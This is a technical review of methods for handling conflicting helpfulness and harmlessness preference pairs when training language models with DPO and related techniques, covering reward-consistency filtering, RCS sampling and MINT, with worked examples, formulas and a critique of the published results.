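# Filtering and replacing conflicting preference pairs in multi-objective training of language models

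## Preference pairs scored on several objectives

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text and adjust it towards the answers people prefer. They usually train it on many thousands of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Training makes responses like the chosen ones more probable and responses like the rejected ones less probable.

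One response can be more helpful than another but also more dangerous, or more correct but harder to follow. A single label of "better" doesn't record these differences, so many datasets score responses on several objectives (also called attributes), such as helpfulness, harmlessness and correctness. The response that scores higher on one objective often scores lower on another, and whoever prepares the training data has to decide what to do with these conflicting pairs. Researchers have argued for quite different approaches, all of which rest on a small set of definitions and formulas.

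### One pair, several labels

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank several responses to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. Helpfulness here means only how well the response addresses the prompt. In their example, a user asks how to make methamphetamine, and a detailed, accurate recipe counts as helpful but extremely harmful. If that recipe is paired with a refusal, the recipe is preferred for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness. In the larger release of the dataset, crowdworkers agreed with one another on about 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons, where chance would give 50%, so some of the apparent disagreement between objectives is probably disagreement between annotators.

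Another way to get labels is to score each response on its own. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with four responses to each prompt. Researchers can then form preference pairs by comparing two responses' scores on each attribute. Two responses can easily tie on a five-step scale, even if they differ in quality. In the successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), for example, a 3 for helpfulness covers any response that is mostly helpful with some room for improvement.

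In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) represent a preference pair as a prompt, two responses and one label per objective. Each label is −1 or 1 and marks the response that the objective favours. They count a pair as conflicting if any two of its labels differ. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) instead counts a pair as conflicting if the differences between the two responses' scores have opposite signs on at least two objectives. The two definitions differ only over ties. A score difference of zero has no sign and so cannot create a conflict, whereas a label with two possible values must favour one response. The score definition is cleaner because it requires at least one objective to favour the first response and at least one to favour the second.

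Conflict in this sense is a property of each preference pair, since two objectives that disagree on one prompt may agree on the next. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) makes this point about human values data and builds a stress test from 7,500 pairs on which helpfulness and honesty disagree.

### The DPO loss

Most of the methods in this debate build on direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It replaces a longer procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to score responses and then use reinforcement learning to raise the score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. DPO pursues the same goal with one loss on the pairs themselves:

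$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=\beta\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen response and *y_l* the rejected one. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting point. The difference ρ(*y*), or log ratio, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response *y*. It measures how much more probable training has made that response. *z* is β times the gap between the two responses' log ratios, where β is a positive constant that sets how closely the model must stay to the reference. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability.

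At the first step the two models are identical, so *z* is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training raises the probability of the chosen response until *z* reaches 2, the loss falls to 0.13. If the rejected response gains probability instead and *z* drops to −2, the loss rises to 2.13. Training averages this loss over the whole dataset and changes the model's parameters to reduce it.

The formula follows from two assumptions. One is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The other is that training aims to maximise reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for distance from the reference model. The best model for that aim has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues rearranged to express the reward of a response as β times its log ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.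 That term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted, leaving *z*. β times the log ratio is therefore called the implicit reward, and a DPO-trained model can also be used to score responses.

A pair influences training more when the model currently ranks it wrongly. Its gradient includes a factor σ(−*z*), which is near 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair firmly in the wrong order and near 0 when they put it firmly in the right one. The loss requires a single winner for each pair, so it cannot account for a second, conflicting label.

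### Dominance, ties and weights

For example, three responses to one prompt might have these helpfulness and harmlessness scores, where higher is better: A (4, 2), B (2, 4) and C (3, 1).

A is better than C on both objectives. One response dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The dominance is strict when it is better on every objective, as A is here. If C had scored (4, 1), it would tie with A on helpfulness, and A would still dominate it, but not strictly. If two responses have identical scores on every objective, neither dominates. Ties matter in practice because the reward-consistency rule in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) requires the chosen response to score strictly higher on every objective, so a pair with a single tie fails the rule even when it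 is not a conflicting pair.

A and B conflict because A is more helpful but B is more harmless. B and C also conflict, even though B's scores add up to 6 and C's to 4, because B is more harmless but C is one point more helpful.

Picking a winner in a conflicting pair requires preference weights, which sum to one and set how much each objective counts. If helpfulness has weight *w* and harmlessness has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are 2 + 2*w* for A, 4 − 2*w* for B and 1 + 2*w* for C. A dominates C and scores one point more at every weight, so the same label is right for every user. The right label for a conflicting pair depends on whose weights apply. A beats B only if *w* is above one half, and C beats B only if *w* is above three quarters. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) concede in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* that adding up weighted scores is itself an assumption, because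 real preferences may not combine linearly.

### The Pareto front of trained models

Dominance can also hold between whole models. Researchers produce a model for each of several weightings of the objectives, have it answer a set of test prompts, and average its scores on each objective. Each model is then a point on a chart whose axes are the objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The Pareto front is the set of achievable points where no objective can be raised without lowering another.

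Nobody knows the true front in a real application. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that better data or a better starting model could move it. Researchers instead plot empirical fronts, the best points that each method reached with everything else held equal. Zhou and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, each used six weightings in steps of 0.2 to plot the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

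A front of average scores gives little information about any single pair of responses. Suppose one model scores (5, 1) and (1, 5) on two prompts, and a second model scores (2, 2) on both. The first model averages (3, 3) and dominates the second, yet their responses conflict on each prompt. A rule about dominance within pairs therefore applies to the training data, and only an experiment can show whether it improves the front.

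### Four ways of applying the weights

Loss weighting, the simplest method, computes a DPO loss from each objective's labels, multiplies each loss by its objective's weight and adds the results. Suppose two objectives disagree on the pair A–B. If *w* is the weight of the objective that prefers A, and *z* is measured as if A were the chosen response, the total is −*w* log σ(*z*) − (1 − *w*) log σ(−*z*). Li and colleagues describe the two losses on such a pair as negatives of each other, but only *z* changes sign. Both losses stay positive, and their weighted gradients cancel where σ(*z*) equals *w*. With equal weights, this happens at *z* = 0, where the relative probabilities of A and B are the same as in the reference model. If helpfulness favours A and has a weight of 0.8, it happens at a *z* of about 1.4. The method uses only the labels and ignores how far apart the scores are. Each new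 weighting also requires a new training run.

DPO soups need only one training run per objective. Developers train a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model with ordinary DPO, then average their parameters using the preference weights. Rame and colleagues devised the averaging for models trained by reinforcement learning, and Zhou and colleagues applied it to DPO as a baseline. The method requires all the models to start from the same pre-trained model, which keeps their parameters close enough to average. The pair A–B enters the helpfulness run with A as the winner and the harmlessness run with B as the winner, so the conflict does not arise until the parameters are averaged.

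Multi-objective DPO, or MODPO, is the method that Zhou and colleagues proposed themselves. It trains on the pairs of one objective, *k*, and brings in the others as a margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big[z-\sum_{j\neq k}w_j\big(r_j(x,y_w)-r_j(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\right)$$

The *r_j* are reward models for the remaining objectives, which developers train beforehand or take from public sources. If all the weight is on *k*, the margin is zero and the loss is the plain DPO loss. Suppose *k* is helpfulness, both weights are one half, and the example scores are rewards. A scores one point higher than C on harmlessness, so the expression inside σ for A over C is 2*z* − 1. A scores two points lower than B on harmlessness, so the expression for A over B is 2*z* + 2. At the first step the loss is 1.31 for A–C and 0.13 for A–B, so the push towards A is much weaker when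 the other response is more harmless. If the helpfulness labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best *z* is 1 for A–C and 0 for A–B, which equal the gaps between the weighted sums. MODPO thus uses the size of the disagreement as well as its direction. It still needs one run per weighting, and each run takes about 4 GPU hours on the safety task, against 13.8 for the reinforcement-learning equivalent.

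Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, postpones the weights until the model writes. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, keep one model per objective and, at each step, choose the next token *s* (a word or piece of a word) that maximises the product of the models' probabilities, each raised to its weight:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(s\mid x,\text{text so far})^{w_i}$$

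Suppose the helpfulness model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.2, while the harmlessness model gives them 0.1 and 0.7. With equal weights, "Sure" scores 0.24 and "Sorry" 0.37, so the answer opens with "Sorry". With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, "Sure" wins by 0.42 to 0.26. Changing the weights requires no training, but all the models must be in memory at once and share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Shi and colleagues also proved that, under the usual penalty for drift, averaging parameters is not guaranteed to produce the best model for a given weighting, which is a weakness of soups in theory. Their own optimality result applies to whole responses, and the token-by-token rule approximates it.

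### What to do with A and B

All four methods accept whatever pairs the developer supplies, and for the pair A–B the developer has three choices.

The simplest way to handle a conflicting pair is to drop it. In the example, B–C would also have to be dropped, leaving A over C as the only training pair. The data would then no longer include B, the most harmless of the three responses.

Another option is to replace the pair with one the objectives agree on. Suppose the model, given another try, writes D (5, 5). D is a dominating response because it is better than both A and B on both objectives, so neither D–A nor D–B is a conflicting pair. (Li and colleagues call such a response "Pareto-optimal", but elsewhere the term covers any response that no other dominates; among A, B and C, both A and B would qualify.) A good new response may not be enough. E (4.5, 3) dominates A, but B is still more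 harmless than E, so E–B is another conflicting pair.

The developer can instead keep A–B with both labels, because the pair records a trade-off of two points of helpfulness for two of harmlessness. A–C records no trade-off, since A is preferred under any weights.

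## The case for training only on pairs that agree on every objective

Developers often train for one objective at a time, for example harmlessness on one dataset and then helpfulness on another. The second stage can undo the first. In *Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the data. People who build a helpfulness dataset select the chosen response in each pair for helpfulness alone, so it may well be more harmful than the rejected one. MODPO and similar methods give such pairs less influence, but Xu and colleagues argue that reweighting has limits when too few pairs serve both objectives. They propose training only on pairs whose chosen response wins on every objective. In the revised version (*Findings of ACL 2026*), they make the stronger theoretical claim that a pair reduces conflict if and only if it passes this test.

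### How the filter works

The test is called reward consistency, and it requires

$$r_j(x,y_w)>r_j(x,y_l)\qquad\text{for every objective } j=1,\dots,k$$

where *r_j*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* on objective *j*. The scores can come from a separately trained reward model or from the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO on that objective alone. The developer scores both responses on all *k* objectives, compares them objective by objective, and drops the pair if the chosen response loses or ties even once.

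Xu and colleagues give an example with three answers to a question about whether siblings should be allowed to marry. An answer that explains the genetic and legal reasons against it scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harmlessness. A vaguer answer that opens with the history of the practice scores 0.5 and 0.8. A bare "no" scores 0.4 and 1.0. The filter keeps the pair made up of the first two answers because the first scores higher on both objectives, and a model trained on that pair should learn to be both safer and more helpful. The bare "no" is less helpful but more harmless than either of the other answers, so it drops out of the training data, as B did in the earlier example.

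The filter keeps a pair only if the chosen response scores higher on every objective, regardless of the margin. It removes a pair whose chosen response scores 2 points higher on helpfulness but 0.01 lower on harmlessness, and keeps one whose chosen response scores 0.01 higher on both. Xu and colleagues count this as a strength, because small errors in the scores will rarely change which response is ahead. That is true when the gaps are wide, but when a gap is narrow, a small error can change whether the pair is kept, and every extra objective adds another comparison that can go wrong.

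### Ties

*STAGE* (2026), a paper on training with 15 objectives, describes the filter as requiring the chosen response to score "higher or equal" on all objectives, which is less strict than Xu and colleagues' definition. This looser rule also drops every conflicting pair. Unlike the strict rule, it keeps a pair whose chosen response scores higher on four objectives and ties on a fifth. Keeping such a pair seems right, since no objective favours the rejected response.

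Taken literally, the "higher or equal" rule would also allow a pair that ties on every objective. Either response could then count as the winner, so the model would learn an arbitrary preference. A developer who applies this looser rule therefore also needs to require that the winner score strictly higher on at least one objective.

Unlike human ratings on short scales, reward models' scores have many decimal places and almost never tie. The two rules would therefore have selected nearly the same pairs in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

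### The gradient lemma

Xu and colleagues support the filter with a lemma about gradients, the vectors that determine how a training step changes a model's parameters. The lemma covers MODPO and sequential preference optimization (SPO), which Lou, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Sequential Preference Optimization* (2024). SPO trains on one objective per round. Like MODPO, it adds a margin to the DPO loss, and it calculates this margin from the models of earlier rounds.

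Let *G*₁ be the gradient on one pair when training on objective 1 alone, and *G*₁₊₂ the gradient when training on both objectives. The difference Δ*G*₂ = *G*₁₊₂ − *G*₁ is what objective 2 adds. According to the lemma, *G*₁ · Δ*G*₂ ≥ 0 if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. If the dot product is negative, the added part points against the original gradient, which Xu and colleagues define as a conflict between the objectives.

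The proof starts from the MODPO loss for two objectives, −log σ(*u*). The pair's label comes from objective 1, and Δ*r*₂ is the chosen response's score on objective 2 minus the rejected response's score:

$$u=\frac{z-w_2\,\Delta r_2}{w_1}$$

The derivative of log σ(*u*) is σ(−*u*). A finished reward model supplies Δ*r*₂, which therefore stays constant as the parameters change, and only *z* contributes to the gradient of *u*:

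$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}=-\frac{1}{w_1}\,\sigma(-u)\,\nabla z,\qquad \nabla z=\beta\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The update moves along a line set by the vector ∇*z*, which doesn't include objective 2. Objective 2 affects only the size of the update, through σ(−*u*), a number between 0 and 1. If the chosen response is also better on objective 2, Δ*r*₂ is positive, so σ(−*u*) rises and the update grows. If it is worse, the update shrinks. Xu and colleagues conclude that objective 2 adds a push in the same direction for consistent pairs and in the opposite direction for the rest.

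The "opposite direction" here refers only to the added part of the MODPO update. Because σ(−*u*) is always positive, the whole update still favours the chosen response over the rejected one however harmful the chosen response is, only more weakly. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* shows that, in general, all objectives share one gradient direction on a given pair and differ only in a multiplier. That multiplier can change sign when each objective supplies its own label, so conflicting gradients can cancel under loss weighting but not under MODPO.

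### Whether "if and only if" holds

The proof tracks what Δ*r*₂ does to the update but passes over the factor 1/*w*₁. In Zhou and colleagues' loss this factor multiplies both *z* and the margin, and it therefore appears twice in the gradient: once in front and once inside σ. Plain DPO on objective 1 has neither, and its gradient is −σ(−*z*)∇*z*. If *G*₁ is the plain DPO gradient, then *G*₁ · Δ*G*₂ ≥ 0 exactly when

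$$\frac{1}{w_1}\,\sigma(-u)\;\ge\;\sigma(-z)$$

Responses A (4, 2), B (2, 4) and C (3, 1) can test this. Objective 1 is helpfulness, objective 2 is harmlessness, and the two have equal weights. A fourth response, F (3, 2.5), is slightly more harmless than A and less helpful. The two "size" columns give the multiplier on ∇*z* without its minus sign.

| Pair | Harmlessness difference | *z* | Size under plain DPO | Size under MODPO | Added gradient | Reward-consistent |
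|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | +1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.46 | same direction | yes |
| A over B | −2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | opposite | no |
| A over F | −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 | same direction | no |
| A over C, later in training | +1 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | opposite | yes |

The first two rows fit the lemma and the last two contradict it. In A over F, the margin lowers σ(−*u*) from 0.50 to 0.38, but the factor 1/*w*₁ doubles it to 0.76. The added gradient points the same way as the original even though the pair conflicts. At *z* = 0 with equal weights, this happens whenever the chosen response is behind on harmlessness by less than about 1.1 points. With a weight of 0.9 on the current objective, which Xu and colleagues use in sequential training, the limit is about 1.8 points.

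In the last row, the lemma fails in the other direction. At *z* = 2, the model already prefers A to C fairly firmly. Because 1/*w*₁ also multiplies *z* inside σ, MODPO's update shrinks faster than plain DPO's as *z* grows, and the added gradient points backwards on a pair on which both objectives agree.

Most of the lemma holds if we take *G*₁ to be the gradient of the MODPO loss with the margin removed but 1/*w*₁ kept, which amounts to DPO with β/*w*₁ instead of β. The factor 1/*w*₁ then appears on both sides of the comparison, and the sign of the added gradient depends only on Δ*r*₂. This seems to be the comparison intended in the proof. SPO doesn't need this change, because the loss that Lou and colleagues derive has no 1/*w* factor. In SPO's second round, the gradient added relative to ordinary DPO has the same sign as the difference in implicit reward on the first objective.

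Even the repaired lemma doesn't justify discarding pairs that tie on the second objective. If Δ*r*₂ is zero, the added gradient is zero, and so is the dot product. The pair then satisfies the lemma's "≥ 0" but fails the strict test. The lemma therefore supports the "at least as good" rule.

A further gap in the extension to three objectives is that the update can grow on a conflicting pair, although Xu and colleagues state that it grows only when the pair is reward-consistent. The formula adds the weighted margins of the second and third objectives before applying σ, so a gain on one can outweigh a loss on the other. With equal weights, a chosen response that is 2 points better on the second objective and 1 point worse on the third has a net margin of +1. At *z* = 0, this raises σ(−*u*) from 0.50 to 0.73, which makes the update larger.

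### From one update to a trained model

Even where it holds, the lemma isn't enough to support the 2026 abstract's claim that reward consistency works by "ensuring improvement across all objectives during optimization". The lemma describes one update on one pair, but training consists of thousands of updates to the same parameters, and an update that helps on one prompt also shifts the probabilities of answers to others. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log ratios, so it can fall while both responses lose probability to a third response that is worse than either. And Δ*G*₂ measures how much the harmlessness score strengthens or weakens a helpfulness update, not which direction would make the model's answers more harmless.

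Lou and colleagues' results show that the gradient formula only weakly predicts the outcome, since the same formula produced different results at two model sizes. They trained Llama 2 models with SPO and, for comparison, with ordinary DPO on one objective after another. At 13 billion parameters, the SPO model gave the better answer more often on all four test sets, two for helpfulness and two for harmlessness. At 7 billion parameters, it won about 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only about 41% of those on harmlessness.

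The case for the filter doesn't depend on the lemma. A plain DPO update on a pair favours harmlessness if the chosen response is the less harmful of the two, and harm if it is the more harmful. Only an experiment can show whether these effects add up to a safer model.

### Training on consistent and inconsistent pairs

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF to make it harmless. They then used that model's implicit reward to score the harmlessness of both responses in every pair of a helpfulness dataset. They called a pair consistent if the more helpful response also had the higher harmlessness score. Finally, they trained the harmless model further with DPO in three separate runs, one on the whole helpfulness dataset, one on only the inconsistent pairs and one on only the consistent pairs.

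The harmless rate is the share of answers to AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, that the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B classified as harmless. The helpfulness figure is the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over that of the original model (before preference training). The original model scores 50% by definition.

| Model | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
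|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.73 | 50.00 |
| After harmlessness training | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Then all helpfulness pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Then inconsistent pairs only | 43.12 | 74.12 |
| Then consistent pairs only | 90.96 | 43.35 |

Training on the inconsistent pairs erased the gains from harmlessness training and left the model slightly less safe than the original. Training on the full dataset did most of the same damage. After training on consistent pairs, the harmless rate was 0.58 points above its starting level. This is best read as no change, since Xu and colleagues report no error margins. The strongest evidence for the filter is that, in this dataset, the damage to harmlessness came from the pairs it removes.

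Training on only the consistent pairs raised the helpfulness win rate by 7.45 points, against 36.39 for the full dataset, so the filter kept about a fifth of the gain. The filtered model was more helpful than the over-cautious model that went into the second stage. But its win rate against the original model was 43.35%, so it had not regained all the helpfulness lost in harmlessness training.

The paper is inconsistent about which helpfulness dataset this was. The main text names UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Appendix B names HelpSteer2 but cites the UltraFeedback paper. The full-data row matches the results that Xu and colleagues report elsewhere for UltraFeedback (56.53 and 72.29), not those for HelpSteer2 (71.24 and 60.24), so UltraFeedback is probably correct, at least for that row. If the two subsets came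 from HelpSteer2, comparing them with that row would mean little.

### Why helpfulness rose so little

In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues suggest that the filter may lose useful information about how to be helpful, and they also attribute the result to the smaller amount of data. When they discuss the same result in 2026, they give only the second explanation. A developer can address a shortage of data by collecting or generating more agreeing pairs, but these won't fully replace the conflicting pairs if the conflicting pairs contain information that agreeing pairs lack.

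A shortage of pairs could also explain some of the good harmlessness results. With the same number of passes through the data, a smaller dataset means fewer updates, and a model that has changed less will keep more of what it learned in earlier training.

But the number of pairs probably isn't the whole explanation. The inconsistent subset was also smaller than the full dataset, yet it raised helpfulness slightly more than the full dataset did and about five times as much as the consistent subset did. Neither version gives the sizes of the two subsets, but if they were even roughly comparable (the 2026 figure for HelpSteer2 implies a 60–40 split), a difference in size can't explain so large a gap.

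A later experiment in the same paper, on HelpSteer2, comes closer to holding the amount of data fixed. It uses RCS, which samples new responses so that nearly every prompt yields an agreeing pair. Xu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the pairs:

| How the pair was chosen | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency requirement | 70.00 | 69.56 |
| Consistent, chosen at random | 86.73 | 55.04 |
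| Consistent, widest helpfulness gap | 84.15 | 62.85 |

Here the consistent pairs kept harmlessness at least 14 points higher, so the benefit in the filtering experiment didn't come only from fewer updates. But they also lowered helpfulness by nearly 7 points, even when Xu and colleagues picked the consistent pair with the widest helpfulness gap. When they picked a consistent pair at random, helpfulness fell by more than 14 points. This suggests that a typical consistent pair provides a weak training signal for helpfulness. The simple filter keeps whatever consistent pairs the dataset contains, so it has the same weakness as random choice and also leaves less data.

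On UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues mixed conflicting pairs into the RCS data, choosing ones that only slightly violated consistency. At a ratio of 20%, the helpfulness win rate rose from 71.13% to 74.28% and the harmless rate fell from 84.42% to 75.00%. The extra pairs also made the dataset larger, which could partly explain the rise in helpfulness but wouldn't by itself explain the fall in harmlessness. The ablations in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* also indicate that excluding every conflicting pair can discard informative supervision and make the trained model worse.

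It is less clear what information is lost. A harmlessness model may score caution highly even when a question is innocent. In the example about siblings, the bare "no" scored 1.0 for harmlessness and the reasoned answer 0.9, though the reasoned answer is hardly dangerous. If such scores are common, the filter would tend to remove pairs in which a full answer beats a guarded one, which are the pairs most likely to help a model that harmlessness training has made too guarded. Xu and colleagues don't test this.

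They also don't report the most direct check on the two explanations, training on a random sample of the helpfulness data with as many pairs as the consistent subset. If that run also gained only about 7 points of helpfulness, the shortage of pairs would be enough to explain the result. If it gained much more, the filter must be removing something the model needs to become helpful.

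## The case for sampling new responses and pairing those that agree

A filter can only keep or discard the pair of responses that a dataset already contains for each prompt. If one response is better on some objectives and worse on others, the developer loses the prompt, even though a model could write new responses to it, and one of those might be better than another on every objective. Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), Xu and colleagues' second method, keeps these prompts and builds new pairs for them.

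### How RCS builds a pair

For each prompt in an existing preference dataset, the developer samples eight responses from the starting model. Adding the dataset's own chosen and rejected responses gives ten responses and 45 possible pairs. A reward model for each objective then scores all ten responses. By default, Xu and colleagues use implicit rewards.

The developer then lists every reward-consistent pair. If 𝒞 is that list, RCS picks the pair with the widest gap:

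$$(y_w',y_l')=\arg\max_{(y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal{C}}\big[s(x,y_w)-s(x,y_l)\big]$$

In sequential training, *s* is the score on the current stage's objective. The first stage uses its dataset unchanged, because there is no earlier objective to damage. In simultaneous training, which Xu and colleagues added in the 2026 version, *s* is the weighted sum of the scores on all objectives. In both cases, the result is an ordinary set of preference pairs, so a developer can train on it with DPO, SPO or a similar method.

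Picking the widest gap also means that no other response among the ten strictly dominates the chosen one. If some response Z did, Z would also strictly dominate the rejected response, and by a wider gap, so RCS would have picked Z instead. But the chosen response need not be the most helpful of the ten, because the most helpful one may be so harmful that it dominates none of the others.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a software developer asks how to get the most out of OpenAI's GPT models. The original chosen response lists practical tips. RCS keeps the original rejected response but replaces the chosen one with a sampled list that also advises the developer to respect ethical guidelines and avoid generating harmful content. Xu and colleagues present the added advice as text that trains harmlessness. But the question is harmless and neither answer looks dangerous, so the higher harmlessness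 score may reflect only the added disclaimer.

### Three rules for choosing from the same samples

Developers already sampled responses and paired good ones with bad ones for a single reward. Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RS-DPO*, drew 16 responses per prompt from a Llama 2 model, scored them with one reward model and kept every pair whose scores differed by more than a threshold. Xu and colleagues adapted this method for several objectives. Their version, RSDPO-W, averages the rewards using the preference weights and pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

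RSDPO-W is closer to the "best-vs-worst" baseline in Khaki and colleagues' experiments than to RS-DPO itself. That baseline did better than training on the original annotations but worse than the threshold rule. RSDPO-W is still a reasonable comparison for RCS, since both methods produce at most one pair per prompt.

Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *MINT*, rank each response by the lower of its objective scores and break ties by the sum of the scores. The highest-ranked response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-ranked becomes the rejected one.

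The three answers about siblings marrying show where the rules part ways:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average, equal weights | Average, 0.8 on helpfulness | Weaker objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.6 |
| Vague answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| Bare "no" | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.4 |

RCS can choose only one pair, the reasoned answer over the vague one, so it picks that pair at any weighting. RSDPO-W picks the same pair at equal weights. When helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, the bare "no" ranks last, and RSDPO-W prefers the reasoned answer to it, which is a conflicting pair. When the weight on helpfulness is below one third, the bare "no" ranks first, and RSDPO-W trains the model to prefer it to the vague answer.

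MINT's rule also pairs the reasoned answer with the bare "no". In practice, Tu and colleagues would discard this prompt because they require a gap of at least 0.25 on the weaker objective, and the gap here is 0.2. Their rule can still select conflicting pairs because it compares only the lowest score of each response.

The rules also differ in whether they require the two scores to be on comparable scales. Averaging helpfulness and harmlessness, or taking the lower of the two, makes sense only if a point on one scale means about as much as a point on the other, which implicit rewards from two separately trained models don't guarantee. In sequential training, RCS doesn't need comparable scales because it compares helpfulness only with helpfulness and harmlessness only with harmlessness.

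### MINT's design and results

Tu and colleagues place the average and the minimum in one family, the power mean of two scores *a* and *b*:

$$M_p(a,b)=\left(\frac{a^p+b^p}{2}\right)^{1/p}$$

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lower of the two scores. A response with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.5, so it ranks above one that scores 0.45 on both. But its geometric mean, the limit as *p* approaches 0, is 0.3, and its minimum is 0.1, so the balanced response ranks higher under both of those rules. MINT uses the minimum so that a large gain on one objective can't compensate for a poor score on the other.

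The main experiment used conversations in which a supporter comforts someone in distress. For each of the supporter's turns, Tu and colleagues sampled eight replies, using temporary instructions to push some towards practical help and others towards rapport. A fixed Llama 3.1 model scored each reply from 0 to 1 on practical help and on emotional quality. They obtained 1,956 training pairs from 300 conversations and trained on them with ordinary DPO.

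Training raised the supervised starting model's score for practical help from 0.53 to 0.72 and its score for emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71, measured on 406 turns from 30 held-out conversations. The average score on the weaker objective rose from 0.37 to 0.64. In a second experiment, on price negotiation, that average rose from 0.583 to 0.657.

The gains were less consistent when the models held whole conversations. In emotional support, MINT stayed ahead of the supervised model through ten turns. In negotiation, its lead on the weaker objective was 0.077 on the first turn but averaged only 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the rule helps most when the starting model is unbalanced.

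These results support training on MINT's pairs, but they don't show that MINT's rule for choosing pairs is better than the alternatives. Tu and colleagues compare their model with the model they started from and with human speakers, but they never train a model on pairs chosen from the same samples by average score. Much of the gain could come from pairing the best of eight replies with the worst, under any sensible rule. The judge that selected the training pairs also graded the results, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's biases.

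### Two objectives in sequence

Xu and colleagues tested RCS in the same setting as the filter, this time using pairs from different methods for the helpfulness stage. "Mixed" combines the original helpfulness pairs with the harmlessness pairs from the first stage. All figures are percentages.

| Data for the helpfulness stage | UltraFeedback: harmless | UltraFeedback: helpful | HelpSteer2: harmless | HelpSteer2: helpful |
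|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (harmlessness training only) | 90.38 | 35.90 | 90.38 | 35.90 |
| Original pairs | 56.53 | 72.29 | 71.24 | 60.24 |
| Mixed | 76.53 | 63.72 | 83.26 | 52.09 |
| RSDPO-W | 74.57 | 66.88 | 80.76 | 55.40 |
| RCS | 84.42 | 71.13 | 84.15 | 62.85 |

RCS beat Mixed and RSDPO-W on both measures and both datasets. It also beat the original pairs on everything except helpfulness on UltraFeedback, where it was 1.16 points behind. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so that gap could easily be due to chance.

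The harmless rate fell by about 6 points on each dataset with RCS, although Xu and colleagues write that the method maintains harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, RCS scored nearly 28 points higher than the simple filter on helpfulness and about 6.5 points lower on harmlessness.

The comparison with RSDPO-W doesn't isolate the effect of the dominance rule, because the two methods also rank pairs differently here. RSDPO-W prioritizes pairs with the widest gap in the average of both scores, while RCS prioritizes those with the widest gap in helpfulness alone. That could explain part of RCS's lead on helpfulness. But RCS also leads in simultaneous training, where both methods rank pairs by the same weighted sum.

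A more serious problem with the comparison to the original pairs is that the learning rates, which set the size of each training step, were different. Xu and colleagues' appendix lists a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ for the original pairs on both datasets, against 2×10⁻⁵ for the RCS pairs on UltraFeedback and 10⁻⁵ on HelpSteer2. Steps five or ten times smaller would tend to preserve earlier training whatever the data, so they may explain some of the 28-point advantage in harmlessness on UltraFeedback. They can't explain all the results, since the RCS models became about as helpful as the others or more so. The appendix lists no separate learning rates for Mixed or RSDPO-W.

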